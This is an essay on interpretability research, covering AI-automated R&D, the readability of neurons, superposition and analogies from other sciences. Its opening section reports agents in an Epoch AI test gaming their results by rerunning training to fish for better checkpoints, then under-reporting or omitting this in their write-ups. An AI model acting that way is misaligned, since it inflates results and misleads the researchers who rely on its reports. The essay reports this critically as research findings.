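AI agents write code and run experiments by themselves. If they could also invent better methods, a shortage of people would matter much less. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a trained language model, and gave each of them 3,000 hours on AI chips. It judged their techniques against a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

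Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training, and apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

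These agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but they still didn't match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to use the method and gave up after several experiments with discouraging results.

This is a single task judged against a single human invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. Epoch AI got a milder result when it tested models on its own everyday work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average.

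Other evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research considerably when people direct it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It also estimated that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on that investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it.

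These findings are compatible, because an agent that fails at a whole project can still double a team's pace by writing its code and running the experiments that people choose. Interpretability researchers need the same help, so their routine work should speed up too. But a bad explanation is harder to detect than a failed attempt to improve a model, and agents that aim for a high score on a poor test may only get better at passing it.

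### Who checks the explanations

Agents could also produce plausible explanations faster than people can check them. If they wrote 1,000 a day and a person needed an hour to check each one, keeping up would take 125 people, more than twice the number of full-time posts in 2024. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each of the agents' results, which Owen and Bye think undercuts the value of using AI for research.

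Trying many explanations also makes it more likely that a false one will pass. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing some test. An agent that tries 100 wrong explanations will find five that pass, on average. If it reports only those, readers see apparent successes and no failures. Transluce's practice of keeping the best-scoring description carries a mild form of this risk.

The best reply is that a computer can test each explanation by intervening in the network, so people don't have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. A second test, which the agent can't rerun and which uses prompts it hasn't seen, would reduce the number of false explanations from five to an average of 0.25. Shilov and colleagues ran their ablations on new prompts and compared their groups with shuffled ones, and neither check required a person to read a description.

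Their ablations show that a group of neurons matters, but they don't show that its label is right. Labels need separate tests, and good labels are testable. For example, if a group detects the plural ending "-s", ablating it should make the model treat a plural word as singular, and Shilov and colleagues found that it does. An agent could check predictions like this on thousands of sentences.

Intervention still can't replace all human judgement. Sutter, Yao and their colleagues showed that a false explanation can pass intervention tests. In one case, a subject's gender seemed to control its verb. An agent could also confirm the incomplete explanation of the bank's network on a million payments without trying one marked "invoice". Agents might do better than people here if researchers rewarded some of them for finding inputs that contradict other agents' explanations, because a single counterexample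 is quick to check.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and more into top-down research. Mechanistic interpretability has used modest resources, however. Moving half of the 50 people in the 2024 estimate to other technical safety research would have increased its staff by less than 5%, based on the 2025 count. Automation also makes routine work cheaper. Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice is more persuasive for the few researchers who can invent new methods, because more money can't quickly increase their number and other safety research needs them too.

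## Imagination: whether researchers misread individual neurons

A field can also lose years to a mistake that most of its members share, and extra people don't help much because newcomers learn the mistake too. Cammarata, who worked on the first circuits in image-recognition networks and is now at Goodfire, thinks this happened to mechanistic interpretability. In October 2026 he argued that researchers, himself included, had misread a few early examples and wrongly concluded that individual neurons were too tangled to study.

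He presents this as a working hypothesis, but some of his readers were less cautious. According to *Media Monitor*, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. In *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, Landymore (2026) presented the essay as an argument that people can "precisely map" how AI models think.

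Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that neurons are readable, that circuits are readable, and that the model is understood. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons. Suppose a model answers a question about the Titanic. Its neurons are readable if people can say what each one responds to and what it adds to the output. Its circuits are readable if people can also explain how those neurons produce the answer together. Understanding the model would mean explaining everything it does in this way, including behaviour nobody has thought to test.

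### The cat, the car and the dogs

A well-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied in *Zoom In*. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the network's last layer.

In 2019 Olah and Cammarata also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there to save space, and their example introduced the idea of superposition. A car might, for instance, slightly activate dog neurons 1, 4 and 7. If no dog ever activated exactly those three, a later neuron could detect the car from that combination.

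The idea greatly changed how people did research. If a network combines unrelated things only because they rarely interfere, many combinations would work almost equally well, so researchers would learn almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron. They would have to untangle the network before studying it, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and studied the resulting features instead of the original neurons.

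Cammarata now rejects both examples. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. As for the circuit, he says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons. Because nothing retrieves the information, he doesn't consider it stored, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation. He also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second one.

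Nothing was found that reads a car feature out of this circuit, which is good evidence that the circuit wasn't storing one in superposition. But a single circuit can't show whether networks in general use superposition. Disproving superposition wouldn't make individual neurons readable either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and polysemanticity as separate problems, since a neuron might respond to many unrelated things for some other reason.

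The V-shape explanation is easy to test. A plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron, and a cat's face should stop activating it when the V is covered. Even if the explanation is right, researchers can't tell from an active neuron whether the picture shows a cat or a car. But people don't usually find the concept of a wheel confusing, even though a wheel may belong to a bicycle or a cart.

### How one neuron comes to mean two things

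Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing also starts responding to something closely related, and then to something related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where the "i" and "y" are not adjacent.

A pair of letters and a phrase would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see that it got from one to the other in two small steps. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas here each new meaning grows out of an earlier one. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in an overlooked part of a 2021 paper he worked on, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, before he had watched neurons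 grow during training. He now reports seeing the pattern everywhere he has looked.

The danger is that people can link almost any two things after the fact. Cats and cars share a V shape, but they also both have two bright round things at the front and are often found in driveways. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how easily such patterns arise by chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

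Recursive generalization suits such tests because it predicts the order in which a neuron starts responding to related text. During training, the neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Researchers could also show people a neuron's main meaning and two possible offshoots, one taken from a different neuron. If people couldn't pick the right one more often than chance, the researchers probably imagined the link.

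### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, for making its last layer so hard to read, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. Developers have since found changes that help deep layers learn better. When he applied such changes and retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy.

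This comparison is better evidence than the reinterpreted examples. If Cammarata were willing to call any neuron interpretable, that would have included the neurons in the messy network. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the judges knew which network each neuron came from.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron, because it has fewer neurons. He found instead that the neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. A neuron that responds to sports cars and vans is much easier to understand than one that responds to sports cars and terriers.

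In the 2023 study *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, however, human participants did not find individual units easier to understand in image models with newer architectures. This result and Cammarata's could both be right if only some architectural changes help, but Cammarata's needs the same kind of test with outside participants.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, describe a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a more recent image model, that responds to several unrelated kinds of picture. They offer a way to split such neurons. For each picture that strongly activates the neuron, they record how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. If pictures of dogs and pictures of violins activate it through different earlier neurons, they divide it into two subunits.

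Suppose a neuron adds up 2 × fur, 3 × strings and 1 × edges. The method might divide it like this:

- dog subunit = 2 × fur + 0.5 × edges
- violin subunit = 3 × strings + 0.5 × edges

For a picture with fur and edges at 1 and strings at 0, the original total is 3. The subunits give 2.5 and 0.5, which also total 3. The split network therefore behaves exactly like the original, whereas an SAE only approximates it. DINOv2 is evidence that some modern neurons really are polysemantic, but researchers may not need a separate network to deal with them.

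### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's essay is of interest mainly for language models, where early results had been poor. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

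Cammarata reports that preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 language model, gave very different results. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the results are similar for much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

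The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates how much has changed because the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons and depends on how well a written description predicts their activations. Cammarata counts poles and asks how many jobs each one has. A neuron that is positive for ships and negative for taxes has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still do two different things. Counting poles is reasonable, since the two signs have opposite effects, but it makes the result look better.

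The result also depends on whether weak activations count. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The table shows how the cut-off for counting an activation could change the result for a hypothetical neuron of this kind.

| Count activations above | What the neuron responds to | Verdict |
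|---|---|---|
| 50% of its maximum | The Titanic and other shipwrecks | One job |
| 25% of its maximum | Also steam engines and ocean voyages | One broad job, or several related ones |
| 5% of its maximum | Also a few recipes | At least one unrelated job |

Researchers more often use percentiles, which can give yet another answer. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, strongly on ten and weakly on the other 990. The top 10% by rank is 100 tokens, 90 of them weak. A cut-off at half the maximum strength would keep only the ten strong ones.

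Errors can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to some unrelated things until Cammarata noticed that in many of these cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it checked only the preceding text. When he examined some small samples of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

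Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. For example, he cares more about why related idioms in two languages share a neuron than about whether they count as one thing or two. This view is sensible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to refute, since anyone who gets 70% may have set the thresholds differently. An independent test would have to fix the thresholds in advance. inneratom-ai announced plans for a labelling study of the 90% claim in late November 2026.

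### Testing neurons by their effects

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly depends on them. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested this by ablating neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept 320 of 4,096 expert neurons at each step. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%.

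For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise in loss would lower the probability it gives to the right next token by about 6% on average. That drop is modest for most purposes, but a few predictions could become much worse than the average.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron in different contexts and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, perhaps because both words contain "ado". The researchers acknowledge that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

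AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways. In one test, a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Finding a neuron's activations in ordinary use is harder. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 others. The neuron would be active in only about one in 54 of the flagged passages.

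The next test measured how much of a neuron's contribution its description captures. The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is impressive because the agents had to write new text, but it shows only that a description captures one thing the neuron responds to, not everything.

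Shone and Dunlap also judged neurons by their contribution, measured as what each one adds to the residual stream. This is how they found the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so anyone who relied on it would miss the neuron's function. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

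These studies support the claim that many neurons are readable, but the evidence depends on the texts researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that confuse models, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would have to predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt. This is a fair test because people most need interpretability when a model meets something unusual, and a neuron that seems readable on ordinary web pages may behave differently on unusual text.

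### Smaller shares, larger numbers

A small share of a model's neurons can still be a very large number. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

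| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading short descriptions of 286,000 neurons for a single token would take nearly 400 hours at five seconds each. The number of neurons that matter may be much lower, because this test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which are not always the ones with the largest effects. One prediction may also depend on very few neurons, as with the six that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an". Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that larger models will be easier to explain because they are sparser.

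The study also shows that Goodfire's percentage depends on which neurons are counted. The 320 neurons are 7.8% of those that Tigges and colleagues ranked, which did not include those in the always-active expert. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs about 12% to stay within the same loss limit.

Models with experts may also look cleaner than they are. A part called the router sends each token to a few experts, so each expert's neurons process only the tokens sent to it. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. This result may not apply to the model that Goodfire used, because inneratom-ai did not test it and its choice of expert depends much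 less on what the token is.

### Where superposition may remain

Individual neurons could be readable even if language models use superposition, as long as it occurs outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition exists in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her argument applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression has no benefit in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

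One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 MLP neurons share a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers at each position, so the stream may have to carry far more signals than it has numbers.

Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A rough calculation shows why. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are present, each at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error in reading one feature is

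√(100 ÷ 4,096) ≈ 0.16

A feature with a true strength of 1 would still be easy to detect. But suppose each of the model's 32 layers also computed with overlapping features and added a new error of that size. If the errors were independent and nothing corrected them, they would add up to about 0.9 (√32 × 0.16), almost as large as the feature itself. The network could use some of its capacity to correct errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

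She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more. A small artificial network had seemed to be a counterexample because it appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the answers it was trained to give, and reports that the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

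None of this proves that neurons in large models never use superposition, and models clearly store more facts than they have neurons. They may do this by combining neurons. A model could recall the Titanic's captain with one neuron for ships, another for captains and another for 1912, none of which is specific to that fact. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

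If Linsefors is right, the main difficulty moves from neurons to the connections between them. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs in which a neuron in one layer could affect a neuron in a later one. Because neurons affect each other through a crowded stream, many unrelated pairs will still have a small connection. Even if researchers had a perfect description of every neuron, they would still have to work out which connections matter.

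### From readable neurons to an understood model

Good descriptions of individual neurons may not combine into a good description of a circuit. Suppose each description has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent. In a circuit of ten neurons, all ten descriptions would be right about 60% of the time. With 100 neurons, that falls to 0.6%. Real errors may do less damage because some neurons are redundant, but the calculation shows why researchers have to test the circuit as a whole.

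Some circuits have passed such tests. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Those results make it plausible that circuits are readable for particular behaviours, but not for a model's behaviour in general. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

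Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention. He gives the example of image models that represent a rabbit using several dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another. Labels for individual neurons could miss this arrangement.

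The harshest criticism concerns the third claim, that researchers are close to understanding the whole model. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This doesn't contradict the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Someone could know 90% of the words in a foreign tax code and still not be able to work out what anyone owes. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand, so Hilton's number is better read as a judgement that they still don't understand nearly all of it. This fits ARC's experience with a 432-parameter network that still lacks a full explanation.

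Chris Potts of Stanford, who is optimistic about interpretability, objects that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. That seems too strong if neurons are readable, because researchers could then do without SAEs. But he is right that explaining how the neurons act together would be no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution.

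Readable neurons could be useful well before anyone understands a whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without training a new detector. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and someone who checked only the models' answers could easily have missed this.

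## Imagination: what neuroscience, physics, biology and philosophy offer

Cammarata changed his mind by re-examining the field's own examples. Other optimists expect new ideas to come from disciplines that have studied complicated systems for much longer. Pessimists also borrow from those disciplines. Hendrycks and Hiscott, for example, compared networks with the weather. A neural network resembles many things in some respect, so an analogy is of little use until it leads researchers to a better method or a new result.

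### Ten electrodes and an alien machine

Pope based much of his 2021 case on a comparison with the brain. He asked readers to imagine that an alien has given them a collection of AI agents, some about as capable as a rat and others as capable as a person. The readers have a few decades to study them under harsh conditions:

- Signals inside an agent run forwards, backwards and in loops.
- Each agent is unique, and its training data is no longer available.
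- Nobody can copy an agent, pause it or rerun it on a different input.
- Researchers can observe an agent only by opening it up and inserting at most ten electrodes. These are much larger than the agent's circuits, and inserting them may damage it.
- Researchers have only the technology and knowledge of the 1960s.

Neuroscientists made discoveries under conditions much like these, though the slow progress on artificial networks might suggest that they would learn almost nothing. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and influenced its behavior. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963.

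Pope inferred that brains must be much more interpretable than the networks of 2021. Evolution didn't select for this, so he thought engineers who aimed for interpretable networks should be able to do even better. He also suggested that dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, might make networks harder to interpret. If 10% of neurons are off at any moment, a network that stores a concept in one neuron loses it 10% of the time. Storing the concept in three neurons reduces that to 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so dropout encourages networks to spread concepts out. Pope thought the sparse connections in brains would instead keep concepts separate.

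One commenter objected that the reward experiments had found something that didn't quite match a human concept, and that ignoring the difference could be disastrous with a superhuman AI. Pope replied that he was comparing how interpretable the two systems are, not proposing to use 1960s methods on AI. The commenter accepted this but thought safety required more, because interpretability tools might help pick out one trustworthy person among ten but would be much less help in rewiring the brains of ten untrustworthy people.

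Locating a reward signal also falls far short of explaining it. Olds and Milner learned where a current changes behaviour, but not how the brain works out what is rewarding. By the modest standard of knowing where to intervene to change behaviour, researchers now understand networks at least as well as brains, since they can make a language model more honest by adding a direction to its activations. The gap that Pope wanted to explain has therefore largely closed, although no one can fully explain either system.

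Pope's suggestion about sparse connections has held up better. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers have much smaller circuits than ordinary transformers do. But they need far more computing power to reach the same ability, whereas Pope expected large gains in interpretability with few drawbacks.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's standard methods on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped 3,510 of its transistors, with all their connections, accurately enough to simulate it. Engineers know that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which add them. Jonas and Kording wanted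 to see whether the methods would lead to a description like this.

They had the simulated chip start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them.

| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors are essential to one game only | Transistors perform simple operations, and none is specialised for a game |
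| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The ones examined do not directly control brightness |
| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is one physical type |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have rhythms, much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
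| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

The first result is easy to misread. Suppose that only Donkey Kong needs to subtract while it starts up. Disabling a transistor used for subtraction would then stop only Donkey Kong, so the transistor would seem specific to that game. Similarly, a neuron whose ablation ruins a model's French could seem specific to French when it isn't.

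Jonas and Kording already had all the data on the chip, so more would not have helped. They concluded that neuroscientists should first test their methods on systems whose workings are known. They also said it would have helped to have experiments that isolate a single computation, methods that look for hierarchy, and better theories. Someone who knew that chips contain adders, for example, could have searched for one.

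They warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, and their chip was only starting up games, which used a limited range of its abilities. The comparison with artificial networks is closer, because interpretability researchers also have complete access to what they study. Some of their best work fits the advice, including the tests of SAEs on artificial data with known features and the study of the modular-addition network. That network performs the same operation on every input, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise its algorithm because they knew the relevant trigonometry.

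The chip study supports the part of premise (3) about a shortage of ideas. A hundred teams using the same methods would have found the supposed Donkey Kong transistors sooner, but would have been no closer to finding the adder.

Méloux and colleagues draw a statistical lesson from neuroscience's dead salmon study. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate from limited evidence and reporting its uncertainty. They also want researchers to ask whether the evidence could ever be enough to single out one explanation. The work on non-unique circuits is a good reason to ask this.

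### Testing a theory of consciousness on a language model

Neuroscience has also provided a theory, global workspace theory, that led to new experiments. It holds that the brain has many specialised processes that run outside awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that these processes can use.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Anthropic researchers drew five properties from the theory. The model should be able to report what is in the workspace, call it up on instruction, reason with it, and use it for many tasks. Most of the model's processing should stay outside the workspace.

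They looked for the first property with a new method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's present and future words, then averages the effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts. In their notation, h is the list of numbers in the residual stream:

J = average of (change in final h ÷ small change in h at this layer)

Because h is a list, J is a grid of numbers. The researchers multiply J by a layer's activations, then convert the result into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say.

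Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three contexts, for an average of 0.5. A push in another direction changes the score by 1.5, −0.8 and −0.7, for an average of zero. Only the first direction prepares the model to say "Spanish" across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions identified this way also had the other four properties. In one experiment, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model's answers to questions then identified the passage's language as French and the country's old currency as the franc. But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It seems to use the workspace to answer questions about the language, but not to routinely write in it.

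In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) proposed further tests based on experiments with people. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but the tests they proposed could have failed. In a test inspired by one of them, the model read about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently needs that early signal to hold back the obvious answer.

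The comparison with the brain is incomplete because the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

The method drawn from global workspace theory finds directions that account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. These directions show which concepts are available to the model without showing how it computed them. The theory has given researchers a useful method and testable results, but a mechanistic explanation would still need to include those computations.

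### What biologists know about organisms

Potts thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who seem undaunted even though living things, unlike neural networks, are not closed, deterministic systems that people built.

Networks are easier to experiment on because they are closed and deterministic. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, change one activation the second time, and know that the change caused any difference in the answer. A biologist cannot do this with a mouse. But Jonas and Kording's methods did not reveal how the microprocessor worked, even though it had all of these advantages and engineers had designed its algorithms.

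Biologists also usually have a more limited goal. They can explain one organ without a complete account of the animal. Potts's comparison therefore supports explaining particular behaviours better than it supports turning a whole network into readable pseudocode. He accepts that current approaches may not be enough and calls for much deeper theoretical work.

Been Kim, then at Google Brain, argued in late 2022 that researchers should study models the way other disciplines study people, including through controlled experiments on behaviour. She cites an experiment of this kind which found that image-recognition networks rely more on texture than on shape. Without that finding, someone who saw a saliency map highlight an elephant's outline might assume that the network recognised the shape, when it may have responded to the texture of the skin.

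### Watching structures form

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, uses a more specific idea from biology in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) to criticise researchers who examine only the finished network. She compares them to Europeans before Darwin, who thought a bird feeding a cuckoo's chick was being hospitable to an honoured guest. That explanation fitted what they saw, but the cuckoo had tricked the bird into raising its young.

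Parts of a network might similarly be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or be side effects that never had a function. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential.

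Ablating the neurons after training tests only whether the finished network relies on them. A network may rely on a part that it would not have needed if training had gone differently, much as a company may rely on an old computer system that it would never install today. Saphra also warns that a neuron may interact with so many others that switching it off does damage unrelated to its supposed function.

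Training can provide positive evidence too. If a structure is responsible for a skill, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra and her colleagues observed this in one type of language model, which began to improve rapidly at difficult grammar right after a certain internal structure formed. Researchers can also train a model many times from different random starting points. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across those runs, they are more likely to be connected.

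Saphra mainly recommends that researchers who analyse a finished model repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This takes little extra work when checkpoints exist, but companies rarely share them for their own models, and share repeated training runs even more rarely. Saphra also accepts that observing training can't replace interventions as a test of cause and effect.

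Studying networks during training has already produced results that studying only the finished network could not. Nanda and colleagues saw the modular-addition circuit forming well before the network's accuracy jumped. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping could match an algorithm to a language model before the model had learned the task, which showed that the match was meaningless. Neither result depends on training resembling natural selection. Biology is useful here because it prompts researchers to ask how a structure came about, which they can answer with ordinary experiments.

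### A physics of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and 12 other researchers argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict overall quantities such as the loss without tracking every weight.

Researchers offer five kinds of evidence that large neural networks can be understood. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions, and others become easier to analyse as their size approaches infinity. Simple laws relate some of the measured quantities. Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings, and very different networks share certain patterns.

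One of these laws concerns the learning rate, written η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose that a network has one weight and that its loss is ½sx², where x is the weight's distance from the best value and s measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope of the loss is then sx, and each step subtracts η times the slope:

new x = x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the best value but ends up closer to it. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weight moves further away. The boundary between these cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

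Real networks have many weights and a more complicated loss. Yet when researchers train a typical network on all its data at every step, the sharpest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Training keeps working because the overshooting moves the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. Theorists can't yet fully explain why the curvature rises.

Developers now use a mathematical rule from related work to adjust settings to a network's width, which lets them find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much larger one. But explaining the loss or the learning rate doesn't identify the algorithm a network has learned.

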